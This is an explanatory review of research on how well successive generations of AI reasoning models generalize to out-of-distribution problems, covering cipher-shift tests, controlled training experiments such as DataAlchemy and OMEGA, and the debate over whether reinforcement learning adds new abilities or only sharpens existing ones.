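# How reliably successive generations of AI reasoning models handle problems outside their training distribution

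## What it means for a reasoning model to leave its training distribution

A reasoning model is a language model that works through a problem at length, in writing, before answering. OpenAI released an early one, o1-preview, in September 2024, and other developers soon followed. Newer generations have mostly scored higher than older ones on exams in mathematics, science and programming. It is harder to tell from these scores how well the models handle problems unlike those they were trained on, called out-of-distribution (OOD) problems, because an exam may closely resemble the training material.

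A shift cipher replaces every letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) gives the example of a shift of three, which turns CAT into FDW. The reader decodes it by moving each letter back three places. The same procedure works equally well for any shift, so "Jryy", which is "Well" shifted by 13, is no harder to decode than "Iqxx", which is "Well" shifted by 12. But people on online forums use the shift of 13, known as rot-13, to hide spoilers and puzzle hints, while hardly anyone uses 12. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) estimated that the shift of 13 is over 100 times as common in Internet text. Someone who can decode one shift can presumably decode the other, yet GPT-4, an OpenAI model that predates the reasoning models, recovered a sentence shifted by 13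 and garbled the same sentence shifted by 12.

A model's training distribution is the range of texts and problems it learned from, together with how often each kind occurs. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, write it as p_train(x), the probability of meeting an input x in training, and count a test as out of distribution (OOD) when its own distribution, p_test, differs from p_train. Taken literally, this definition covers almost every test. A test consisting only of rot-13 messages would count because such messages are a tiny fraction of the web, yet nobody would call rot-13 unfamiliar. In practice, researchers mean that the test concentrates on inputs for which p_train is very low. This makes OOD a matter of degree, and Pleiss and colleagues use three grades of familiarity.

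McCoy and colleagues use Bayes' rule to explain why frequency matters even when a task is mechanical. The best output for a given input maximizes P(input | output) × P(output). When the task is decoding a cipher, only one plain sentence fits a given coded message, so the first factor is zero for every other sentence and the second factor, how ordinary the sentence is, should not affect the answer. But a network trained on few examples of the cipher estimates the first factor badly. It leaves some probability on several candidate sentences, so how ordinary each one is affects which it chooses. The argument describes the problem a model has to solve and makes no claim about the calculation inside it, but it implies that models will make more errors on rare tasks and when the correct answer is improbable text.

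### Four meanings of "out-of-distribution"

Researchers apply the label to at least four different things, and success at one of them says little about the others.

The shift of 12 is an example of rare content, where the kind of task is well known but the particulars are unusual. McCoy and colleagues used other pairs like this. For example, multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32 appears often on the web because it converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, while multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31 is no harder but has no use. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) applies the idea to programming, using tasks in esoteric languages that few people write, with mainstream languages as the baseline.

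A problem may also combine known steps in a way that was absent from the model's training. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) illustrates this with strings of letters. The training example shifts every letter of APPL by 13 to give NCCY, then moves the first letter to the end to give CCYN. A test on PALP uses the same letters in a new order, whereas a test on APPY includes a letter, Y, that is not in APPL. *Mirage* calls the PALP test "compositional" and reserves "out of distribution" for the APPY test. Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, count new combinations as OOD when the training data contain every individual step but no complete solution of the target task. Two papers can therefore disagree about whether models "generalize out of distribution" only because they define the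 term differently.

A low score on longer instances of a known problem may reflect a small, steady error rate rather than a failure to generalize. Liang and colleagues prove a bound for a task of T steps, each taking k tokens (words or word fragments). The error on the whole task is at most the sum of the errors on the single steps, times a factor that grows with k but does not depend on T. The sum itself may still grow with T. For example, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors, finishes a ten-step problem correctly about 90% of the time and a hundred-step problem about 37% of the time, though the longer problem is unfamiliar only in its length.

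The last kind of problem has new rules, which the solver has to work out from the problem itself. The best-known examples are in ARC-AGI, a series of abstract puzzles that the researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Such problems are closest to what people mean when they ask whether a model can reason about something new. Their novelty is also the hardest to guarantee, because a rule that seems new to the puzzle's designer may closely resemble one in the training data.

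Real tests mix different kinds of distribution shift. An esoteric programming language, for instance, combines rare content with rules that conflict with the conventions of ordinary code, and a long program in it adds length as a third shift.

A problem can be new or difficult without being outside a model's training distribution. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) has new questions every year, which cannot be in the data of a model that finished training earlier. But they come from the same branches of school mathematics as decades of older questions, and the answer is always a number. Similarly, chess has around 10^43 legal positions, so players need only a few moves to reach one that nobody has recorded, but most such positions still look like ordinary chess. A difficult exam question can also be familiar in every respect, while the shift of 12 is easy despite being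 unfamiliar.

### Judging distance from data that outsiders cannot see

Measuring how far a problem lies from a model's training data requires access to that data, which developers rarely publish. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, is among the more open developers. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) notes that the company released the code, training procedure and weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) of its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, but not the training data. OpenAI released neither the training procedure nor the chains of thought of o1. Even with full access, the distance would be hard to measure because there is no agreed measure of similarity between problems. A cipher that shifts each letter by 12 places is very close to one that shifts by 13 if one compares the procedures, but far from it if one compares the strings of letters they produce.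 Researchers therefore use proxies for distance from the training data.

One proxy for how common a task is in training data is how often it appears online. McCoy and colleagues searched C4, a public collection of web text, for phrases such as "Caesar cipher" and "rot-12", then removed false hits by hand (ROT2, for example, is also the name of a gene). For sorting tasks, they counted 95,492 occurrences of "in alphabetical order" and 629 of "in reverse alphabetical order", a ratio of about 150 to 1. The method assumes that C4 resembles the training data of OpenAI's models and that people demonstrate a task about as often as they mention it. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that both assumptions are imperfect. The method is weaker still for reasoning models, because developers also train them on collections of practice problems that never appear on the web. For example, a company could train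 a model extensively on all 25 Caesar cipher shifts, and web counts would not show it.

Pleiss and colleagues also use a database, treating a chess position as familiar if it occurs at least 1,000 times in a collection of master games on the website Lichess. For intermediate positions, they play ten random legal moves for each side and discard any result that is in the database. For unfamiliar ones, they place the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares, which yields legal boards that human play would almost never produce. Chess is useful here because its rules stay the same throughout, so a model that knows how the pieces move knows enough to make a legal move on any of these boards.

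The date a problem was written is a simpler proxy. A model cannot have memorized a problem written after its training ended. DeepSeek's researchers, for example, scored R1 on programming problems from August 2024 to January 2025. But a new problem can still be similar in kind to those in the training data, and this proxy requires a reliable date for the end of training.

Organizers of hidden test sets withhold the problems so that developers cannot train models on them. This protects against copying as long as the problems stay secret. Developers can still train on similar ones, and organizers usually publish some examples so that entrants know what to expect.

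Researchers can know exactly how far a test problem lies from the training data only if they create that data themselves. They generate all of it, train a model on it from scratch and then change one thing in the test. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) uses training data in which certain words tend to fill certain roles, then reverses those pairings in the test. The reversal makes a model answer wrongly if it has learned the pairings, but not if it has learned the underlying rule. However, these models are far smaller than commercial ones, and Pleiss and colleagues doubt that findings from small networks carry over, since scale can change how a language model behaves.

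None of the proxies is good enough alone, but they fail in different ways, so a result that holds under several deserves more trust than a large effect under one.

### How developers train a reasoning model

A reasoning model starts as a base model that has learned to predict the next token in a large body of text. DeepSeek's base model, DeepSeek-V3, learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. The base model becomes a reasoning model mostly through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes this process in unusual detail for R1-Zero, a preliminary version of DeepSeek-R1.

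For each question the model writes 16 attempts, each with a chain of thought followed by an answer. A program checks the final answer against the correct one, or runs the code against test cases, and also checks the format. It does not grade the reasoning. Each attempt i then receives an advantage,

A_i = (r_i − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards),

where r_i is its reward, and training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. If four of the 16 attempts are right, and all follow the format, a right one gets about +1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every attempt equals the average and the question teaches the model nothing. The method therefore learns from problems that the model solves some of the time.

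R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each and went through its question set 1.6 times, which implies a set of roughly 200,000 questions. Without being instructed to, it wrote longer chains of thought, and it began to check its work and try alternatives. Its average score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. R1-Zero also mixed languages and wrote text that was hard to read, so DeepSeek added more stages for the final R1. The model first imitated a few thousand worked examples in a conversational style, then went through more reinforcement learning, then imitated about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others, and finally went through reinforcement learning that included general requests.

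A reasoning model doesn't have a single training distribution, because it learns from web text and, in a different way, from a much smaller set of problems whose answers a program can check, mainly in mathematics, code and logic. A problem can be rare in the first and common in the second. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) expected o1 to show the effects of both kinds of training. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, they confirmed this, finding that o1 did far better than its predecessors on rare tasks but was still sensitive to how probable the answer was.

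Users can also adjust how much a finished model reasons. OpenAI added a reasoning effort setting in December 2024, and its levels now run from "none" through "low", "medium" and "high" to "max", though a model need not support them all. According to OpenAI's developer guide, a model may write from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem. However, Marjanović and colleagues found that R1's accuracy on a problem falls once the chain of thought passes a certain length.

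Comparisons between generations can mislead if testers leave reasoning effort at its default. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records that the default was medium for GPT-5, none for GPT-5.1, and medium again for GPT-5.5. A tester who used the defaults would have compared GPT-5 with reasoning to GPT-5.1 without it. GPT-6 Astra does not accept "none", so testers cannot turn off its reasoning to see what difference it makes.

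### The generations

A generation here means one step in a developer's line of models. The table lists the generations most relevant to the evidence on unfamiliar problems.

| Group | OpenAI | Other developers |
|---|---|---|
| Chat models | GPT-3.5 Turbo (March 2023), GPT-4o (May 2024) | |
| First reasoning models | o1-preview (September 2024) | DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) |
| 2025 models | o3 (April), GPT-5 (August) | Gemini 3 Flash (December) |
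| 2026 models | GPT-5.5 (April), GPT-5.6 Sol (July), GPT-6 Astra (September), GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February), Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 4, Claude Fable 5.2 (by mid-November) |

Anthropic makes the Claude models and Google makes the Gemini models. Some dates depend on what counts as a release. OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 Sol to a limited group on 26 June 2026, according to its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), and to all developers on 9 July. GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, according to Rojas's *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (2026). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) shows that OpenAI was comparing Astra with Claude Fable 5.2 by then.

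It is hard to study new models carefully before they are replaced. Pleiss and colleagues collected their GPT data in September and October 2025, when GPT-5 was OpenAI's newest generation. OpenAI released six more flagship models in the fifteen months between GPT-5 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Much of the best-controlled evidence is therefore about models that their makers have since replaced, and it applies to the newest models only by extrapolation.

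### Reliability and the generalization gap

Average accuracy is the share of answers a model gets right. Reliability is a stricter notion: how steadily the model is right over repeated runs and over equivalent versions of a problem, and whether it signals when it may be wrong. Two measures capture the part about repeated runs. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, and all-k is the chance that every one of them is. For a problem that a model solves with probability p on each independent attempt,

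pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and all-k = p^k.

If a model has a 0.9 chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt (p = 0.9), then over five attempts (k = 5) it has a 99.999% chance of solving it at least once (pass@5) and a 59% chance of solving it every time (all-5). Pass@5 matters when answers are easy to check, as with a proof that a computer verifies, while all-5 matters when someone has to act on all five answers without checking them.

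Two models with the same average accuracy on a set of problems can have different all-5 and pass@5 scores. One model might solve each problem in nine runs out of ten, while another always solves the same 90% of the problems and never the rest. Both average 90%, but the first scores 59% on all-5 and nearly 100% on pass@5, while the second scores 90% on both. The second is easier to work with in one respect, because a user can learn which problems not to give it. R1-Zero showed some of the first model's inconsistency on the 2024 AIME. Its single attempts were right 77.9% of the time, and Guo and colleagues raised the score to 86.7% by taking the most common answer among several attempts.

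The generalization gap is the distance between a model's performance on familiar problems and on unfamiliar ones. One can state it as a difference, familiar accuracy minus unfamiliar accuracy, or as a ratio, unfamiliar accuracy divided by familiar accuracy, where 1 means no gap. Whether a new generation appears to have narrowed the gap can depend on the measure. Suppose an older model scores 60% on familiar problems and 30% on unfamiliar ones, and a newer model scores 90% and 60%. The difference is 30 points for both, so by that measure the gap is unchanged. The ratio rises from 0.5 to 0.67, so the gap has narrowed. If one compares error rates instead, the older model fails 1.75 times as often on unfamiliar problems as on familiar ones and the newer model four times as often, so the gap has widened. Pleiss and colleagues define their ratio for measures of either success or error. In chess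 they mostly measure losses, in hundredths of a pawn, so a ratio above 1 means the model does worse on unfamiliar problems.

Any version of the gap also misleads when scores are very low or very high. A model that plays at random does equally badly on every kind of position, so its ratio is near 1. Pleiss and colleagues therefore accept the ratio only where performance on familiar positions beats chance. A model that scores close to 100% on both kinds of problem shows no gap because the test is too easy to reveal one. McCoy and colleagues suspected this of o1, and a gap appeared when they made some of the tasks harder.

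## Training experiments in which the data is known

The strictest training experiments use only data that the researchers created, which keeps the models small and the tasks narrow. Others take an open model and control only its last stage of training, usually reinforcement learning. A test can then be outside the distribution of that last stage but still resemble web text used to train the model earlier.

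### Strings of letters and two operations

Chengshuai Zhao and seven colleagues built an environment called DataAlchemy for their August 2025 paper, *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* It contains strings of two to six capital letters and, in the main experiments, two operations. Rotation applies the rot-13 cipher, and shift moves the first letter to the end. Rotating APPLE gives NCCYR, and shifting that gives CCYRN. Shifting first gives PPLEA, and rotating that also gives CCYRN. The order never matters, because rotation changes each letter the same way wherever it is in the string.

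Each training example consists of a string, two markers that name the operations to apply, the intermediate string and the answer. The intermediate string is the chain of thought, so the researchers can score it separately from the answer. Their models got the whole chain right 100% of the time when the combination of operations was in the training data. The models scored 0.01% on a new combination of two familiar operations and 0% when the test included an operation absent from training.

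The 0% result is weaker evidence of poor reasoning than it seems, because the data represents each operation only by an arbitrary marker. Neither a model nor a person who had never seen the marker for the shift could work out what it means. The 0.01% result is more informative because that model had been trained on both operations.

| Trained on | Tested on | Intermediate string right | Answer right |
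|---|---|---|---|
| rotate–rotate, rotate–shift, shift–rotate | shift–shift | 100% | 0.01% |
| rotate–shift, shift–rotate, shift–shift | rotate–rotate | 100% | 0.01% |
| rotate–shift | shift–rotate | 0% | 100% |
| shift–rotate | rotate–shift | 0% | 100% |

When the test asked for two shifts, the model did the first correctly and then seems to have rotated. Every training chain that began with a shift had continued with a rotation, so this habit had never caused an error. Chains that began with a rotation could continue either way, so the model had learned to read the second marker there, but it did not apply that skill to chains that began with a shift. The few correct answers were luck, because rotating and shifting give the same result for some strings, such as ANAN, which becomes NANA either way. Only 26 of the 456,976 four-letter strings have this property, or 0.006%, which accounts for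 the whole score after rounding.

The lower half of the table shows the opposite mismatch. A model trained on only one order of the two operations wrote its steps in that order even when the test required the other, but still got every answer right because the order doesn't affect the result. Zhao and colleagues checked this explanation by adding a third operation, which reverses the string. Order does matter when reversal is combined with the shift, and models trained on one order of that pair scored 0% on the other, for both steps and answers.

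In the length tests, a model trained only on strings of four letters got none right at two, three, five or six letters. It tended to write four letters whatever the question. Given IGLLQ, for example, it answered TYYV instead of TYYDV. Performance improved when the researchers packed the training text so that it exposed the model to a range of lengths. In the format tests, they inserted, deleted or replaced symbols in the question, and accuracy fell steadily as they changed more of them. Inserting a meaningless symbol reduced accuracy the most.

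Very little new data fixed the models' failure on unseen operations. They quickly learned to handle the missing kind of example after further training in which it made up a share of about 0.00015, or about 70 examples if that is a share of all four-letter strings. Zhao and colleagues call such training a patch, which widens the distribution slightly without giving the model any abstract ability. But if the models needed so few examples to learn a new combination, they had presumably retained much of what they learned from the old ones. The experiment shows that the models did not generalize unaided but were close to being able to.

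### How far this carries to large models

Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in all the models they trained from scratch, which had between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters (weights). They also fine-tuned two ordinary language models on the letter strings. On new combinations, LLaMA3-8B, with 8 billion parameters, scored 8.52% and Qwen3-14B, with 14 billion, scored 0.01%. Both scored 100% on two-step problems, the length used in training, and almost 0% on problems with one or three steps.

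Model size therefore doesn't explain the result, at least up to 14 billion parameters, but a lack of variety in the training data may. A model trained from scratch on DataAlchemy gets problems of only one length and format, whereas a commercial model's training data includes enormous numbers of problems that vary in both. The fine-tuned models had also been trained on varied data, but the researchers then trained them for 24,000 steps of 128 examples, or about three million examples of one rigid pattern. A model can learn from this to follow the pattern regardless of the question. The result is good evidence about narrow fine-tuning, but weaker evidence about how a broadly trained model handles something new.

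Cao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models*, got a more hopeful result from artificial training data. They trained two models of about 8 billion parameters to imitate two larger models' written solutions to about 16,000 symbolic problems. The problems were of three kinds: finding truth values that satisfy a logical formula, predicting the next number in a sequence, and working backwards from a goal to the facts that would explain it. They then tested the trained models on problems in ordinary language, including detective puzzles and checking claims from Twitter and Wikipedia. Accuracy rose by up to 14.60 points, and training on the logical formulas generally helped most.

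That is the best result among many combinations of model and method. Training on all three kinds together did worse on the realistic tasks than training on any one of them. Nobody outside the companies knows how many detective puzzles the two models had already been trained on. The gains may come from symbolic training helping the models use older knowledge, which a model trained from scratch on letter strings does not have. Still, the letter-string experiments alone would have suggested no transfer at all.

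### A bound on the test error

Zhao and colleagues support their experiments with a theorem. It states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R_test ≤ R̂_train + 2B·TV + B·√(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

R_test is the expected error on the test distribution, R̂_train is the average error on the n training examples, and B is the largest possible error on one example. TV is the total variation distance between the training and test distributions, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they do not overlap.

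The theorem sets an upper limit on error, so it cannot show that distance causes failure. The inequality also holds for a model that has learned the right rule and makes no errors however far the test lies from the training data. Once TV reaches one half, the limit is uninformative, because the middle term is then at least B and no error can exceed B. In the tests on new combinations, the training and test sets do not overlap, so TV is 1 and the limit is at least twice the largest possible error. The factor of 2 is unnecessary for an error between 0 and B, but without it the limit would still be at least B when TV is 1.

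The proof has a separate flaw. Its last term comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent quantities is likely to stray from its expected value. The proof treats the errors on the training examples as independent, which they are if the model is fixed before the examples are drawn, but a trained model has been fitted to those examples. Consider a lookup table that stores the answers for 10,000 randomly chosen four-letter strings and so has zero training error. If the test strings come from the same distribution and δ is 0.05, the theorem limits the error on them to 1.2% of B, yet the table has no entry for about 98% of them. The standard repairs are to measure R̂_train on separate examples from the training distribution or to add a term for the flexibility of the model. Either would make the theorem valid, but it would still give no information about the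 experiments.

A second theorem in the appendix, that success falls exponentially as a task becomes more novel, adds little. Its premise is that each new element multiplies the chance of success by a fixed factor below one, which already implies exponential decline. The evidence for DataAlchemy comes from the experiments.

### Learning a method from the final answer

DataAlchemy's models learn by imitating written steps, but reasoning models learn largely from rewards for correct final answers. It is not obvious why such rewards should teach a method that works on longer problems. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, January 2026) proves that they do for one simple task, provided the training includes enough easy cases.

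The task uses two separate chains of n points each. The model receives all the links in arbitrary order, followed by a starting point on one of the chains, and has to name the end of that chain. It may write other points first, and its attempt finishes when it writes the end of either chain. The reward is 1 for the correct end and 0 for the wrong one. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, a transformer (the type of network behind language models) of fixed depth cannot solve every such problem in a single step, but it can with intermediate steps. It can follow the chain directly to the end or move back and forth along it for any number of steps first, and the reward is the same either way.

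The condition concerns the simplicity mass, which Ran-Milo and colleagues define as the probability that a training problem starts within a given distance of the end of its chain. If a fixed share c of the problems start within some constant distance, then after a training time proportional to n²/(cε²) the model takes each step forward with probability at least 1 − ε from any starting point, including ones further from the end than any in training. If every training problem instead starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain's length from the end, the model's behaviour stays practically unchanged for a time that grows exponentially with n.

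The reason is that an untrained model often jumps to an unrelated point. After a jump, it is equally likely to finish at either end, so the reward doesn't depend on whether its earlier steps were good. If the chance of a jump is 20% at each step, the model completes three steps without a jump about half the time, and thirty steps about once in 800 attempts. Only problems that start near the end therefore provide a useful signal. Some attempts at distant problems still earn the reward, but mostly by luck, so reinforcing them teaches the model almost nothing.

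The proof covers a one-layer network with a simplified form of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different parts of its input. It also assumes that the model starts with a slight preference for stepping forwards. To see whether the result holds more widely, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open model with 3 billion parameters, on systems of arithmetic equations in which some variables depend on others. They tested it on problems of complexity 15. Training only on easier problems, with a mixture of complexities from 1 to 10, gave an accuracy of 91.6%, compared with 52.9% for training only on problems of complexity 15. A mixture of complexities from 1 to 15 gave 96.2%.

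An additional experiment held the number of difficulty levels and the share of the hardest problems fixed, and easy problems still helped, so variety alone does not explain the effect. The results match the theory only loosely in other respects. An accuracy of 52.9% is far from the near-total standstill in the theorem. The theorem would also allow training on very easy problems alone, which failed in the experiment. But the improvement from easy problems is large, and the step from complexity 10 to 15 contrasts sharply with the failure of the DataAlchemy models, which had seen only one length and could not handle one extra letter.

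### Harder problems, combined skills and new strategies

Sun, Hu and colleagues (*OMEGA*, 2025) ran a broader test of what reinforcement learning teaches. They wrote roughly 40 programs that generate mathematics problems, each covering one type at graded levels of difficulty. For each setting, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 1,000 problems and then tested it on problems that differed from those in a particular way.

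The researchers trained the model on the two lowest difficulty levels of a problem type and then tested it on higher ones. It did best on zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from a list of clues who owns or does what. Accuracy started at about 30% and rose by 61 points at the trained levels and by 53 points above them. In geometry the gains were 31 and 8 points. For finding the greatest common divisor of two integers, training on levels 1 and 2 raised accuracy at level 3 from 6% to 10%. Accuracy at level 5 stayed at 3%, even when the researchers extended the training to level 4.

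Combining skills was harder. The model practised two skills separately and was then tested on problems that needed both. For example, it practised finding the greatest common divisor of integers and finding the roots of polynomials, then had to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials. Accuracy on the separate skills often improved a great deal. On geometry problems about rotating a polygon and its diagonals, it rose by nearly 70 points from 13%. On the combined problems, it mostly rose by 6 points or less, and it did not rise at all for greatest common divisors with polynomial roots. It rose by 7.5 and 15 points for two other pairs of skills, but these gains shrank when the researchers replaced one skill in the pair with a similar one.

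The last group of tests needed a strategy that the training did not teach. In one case the model practised on cubic equations that it could solve by trying a list of possible fractions. A test problem was then

x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0,

where no fraction works. The substitution x = t − 2/t turns it into a quadratic equation in t⁵, which is easy to solve. Accuracy on problems of this sort stayed low after training and was often 0%. One setting improved by 10 points, but only because the familiar method happened to work on some of the simpler test problems. In another, which asked for the rank of a matrix, training did harm. Accuracy on the familiar problems rose by 56 points, while accuracy on the ones that needed a different approach fell by 30 points from 70%. The model had been able to solve many of these before the training, and practice with one method apparently drove out the other.

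These results fit the distinction in DataAlchemy between repeating a known procedure and recombining known parts. However, the training used only a thousand problems, about half a percent of the number DeepSeek seems to have used for R1-Zero. Training a small model on a single type of problem also does little to keep several strategies available. OMEGA shows that reinforcement learning does not reliably produce new combinations or strategies as a by-product of practice, but it leaves open what happens when the training rewards a wide variety of them.

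### Transfer between mathematics, code and knowledge

Reasoning models may also face problems in subjects they weren't trained on. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 open models before and after reinforcement learning, using 16 sets of problems in mathematics, programming and knowledge-intensive fields such as law, medicine and finance. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 points in the subjects covered by that training and fell by 3.19 points in the others.

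Individual models differed widely from these averages. One programming model with 7 billion parameters gained 30 points in its own subject and lost 23 elsewhere, while a larger model from the same family gained about 25 points in its own subject and about 24 elsewhere. Eight of the 18 models got worse in their own subject, and twelve got worse outside it. These models came from different developers with different data and methods, so the comparison is better evidence of what to expect from an arbitrary open model in early 2025 than of the effects of reinforcement learning itself.

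Hu and colleagues therefore trained three models themselves, all starting from the same small model with 1.5 billion parameters. Each practised on 40,000 problems from one of the three areas. The model trained on mathematics gained 3.13 points on mathematics and lost 1.81 points on everything else taken together. It also improved at programming, so the losses were in the knowledge tasks. The model trained on knowledge tasks improved at mathematics but not at knowledge tasks. The researchers' explanation is that mathematics and code share a structure of exact, checkable steps, whereas a legal question has little in common with a medical one.

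Repeating the mathematics training with another algorithm gave almost the same result. Starting from a different model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, gave a gain of 6.47 points in mathematics and 1.41 points in other subjects. The gap between mathematics and other subjects was as wide as before, but there was no loss in the other subjects, so a decline there is not inevitable. The original result is also harder to interpret because the starting model had already learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1, and may have gained much of the transferable benefit of reasoning practice before the experiment began.

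### Whether the training adds abilities

A model can get better at unfamiliar problems by acquiring a new ability or by using an old one more often. In April 2025, Yue, Chen and colleagues started a long dispute by arguing in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that reinforcement learning, as developers then practised it, only makes models use old abilities more often. They compared base models with the same models after this training, using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts in mathematics, programming and problems with images. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

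Two invented problems illustrate how the curves can cross. Suppose the base model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 2%, while the trained model solves A in 90% and never solves B. Training then raises the average success rate on a single attempt from 16% to 45%. Over 256 attempts, however, the base model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model solves only A.

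Lucky guesses could explain such a result, since a model that makes hundreds of attempts may hit a numerical answer by chance. Yue and colleagues therefore checked the reasoning by hand. Among school-level problems that the base model solved in under 5% of attempts, 24 of 25 had at least one correct chain of thought. On the 2024 AIME the figure was five of six, leaving out one unclear case. The curves also crossed on programming problems, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests. In a check of only two problems, the researchers found that the trained model's solutions were among those the base model was likely to write. Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's solutions, instead raised the curve at every number of attempts.

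Yue and colleagues acknowledge that random typing would eventually produce any solution, so their claim that an ability was "already in the base model" relies on the base models having succeeded within a realistic number of attempts. For longer problems, the distinction between sharpening an existing ability and learning a new one becomes blurred. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will succeed about once in ten billion attempts, which is effectively never. If training raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the model will solve the problem in about 35% of attempts without having learned a single new step. This could accurately be called either sharpening or a new ability. OMEGA's results on combined skills suggest that training on separate skills often does not produce such gains.

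Several studies from 2026 confirm that reinforcement learning can raise a model's accuracy on a single attempt while lowering its chance of solving a problem in many attempts. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that it raised the single-attempt accuracy of Qwen3-14B by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64, the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts, from 66.7% to 63.3%. According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), the losses occur on problems that the base model rarely solves. A training run makes only a few attempts at each problem, so it often produces no correct answers to these that could be reinforced, while its updates continue to change the model. The paper proposes keeping the model close to its original behaviour on such problems. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examined models' internal representations and concluded that the training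 changed which outputs they favour but not how they represent errors in arithmetic.

The newer figures also complicate the claim that nothing is gained. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) found that models given standard training could no longer solve 6.3% of the problems the base model could solve, but newly solved 5.4%. Some of these changes are probably due to chance. A problem that a model solves once in a thousand attempts will go unsolved in 256 attempts about 77% of the time, so it can appear to be lost or gained when the model's ability hasn't changed. But a small net loss can still include real gains that are outweighed by larger losses.

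In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) object to Yue and colleagues mainly on the grounds that most of an ordinary training run goes to problems the model can already solve. If a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, its estimated chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) is already indistinguishable from 100%. More training on that problem cannot raise pass@256, but it continues to narrow the range of solutions the model tries. In their own run with a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, training from the fifth pass through the data to the twentieth raised single-attempt accuracy from 37.3% to 37.7% but lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

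They then trained only on problems for which all eight attempts had failed. Pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the base model's. The model could learn without any successes to reinforce because their formulation gives a wrong answer a reward of −1, so eight failures can still push the model away from what it tried and towards something else. Under the formula DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, eight equal rewards would have had no effect. The experiment is the strongest evidence against the claim that reinforcement learning cannot extend what a model can solve. It also supports part of what Yue and colleagues observed, because ordinary training reduced pass@256.

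The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on what the model learned beforehand. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints, copies of a model saved partway through its initial training. This raised both pass@1 and pass@32, but it raised only pass@1 if the model had first been trained on worked solutions to the same questions. This is probably because the solutions had already taught the model most of what it could have discovered for itself.

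Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change their result. Long runs are difficult because the usual method penalizes a model for drifting from a fixed reference copy of itself. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated with later work, explains that this penalty eventually outweighs the reward and that training stalls after a few hundred steps. A method called ProRL avoids this by periodically replacing the reference copy with a recent version of the model. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that doing so allowed further progress after one extended run suddenly got worse at competitive programming. The paper that introduced ProRL argues that prolonged training does expand what a model can solve.

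The length of training may therefore account for part of the disagreement. One of the programming models Yue and colleagues tested was trained for 832 steps, while R1-Zero, which had a far larger base model, was trained for about twelve times as many. No developer has published the same comparison for a leading commercial model, because doing so would require releasing the version from before reinforcement learning.

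## Familiar problems in rare or altered versions

Outsiders cannot retrain a commercial model or search its training data, but they can test it on two versions of a problem that require the same reasoning and differ only in wording, numbers or familiarity. If the model solves the common version but fails on the rare one, it has not applied a method that works for both, and familiarity is the obvious explanation for its success.

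The argument requires the two versions to be equally difficult, which is hard to arrange. The alphabet has 26 letters, so moving a letter 13 places forwards has the same result as moving it 13 places back. A model that decodes in the wrong direction still gets a rot-13 message right, but turns a message with a shift of 12 into nonsense. This, rather than rarity, could explain some of the gap between the two ciphers. But GPT-4's mistakes often look different. Given "Well, if they don't come, so be it" encoded with a shift of two, GPT-4 answered "Well, if there isn't cake, to be it". It started correctly and then drifted towards plausible English.

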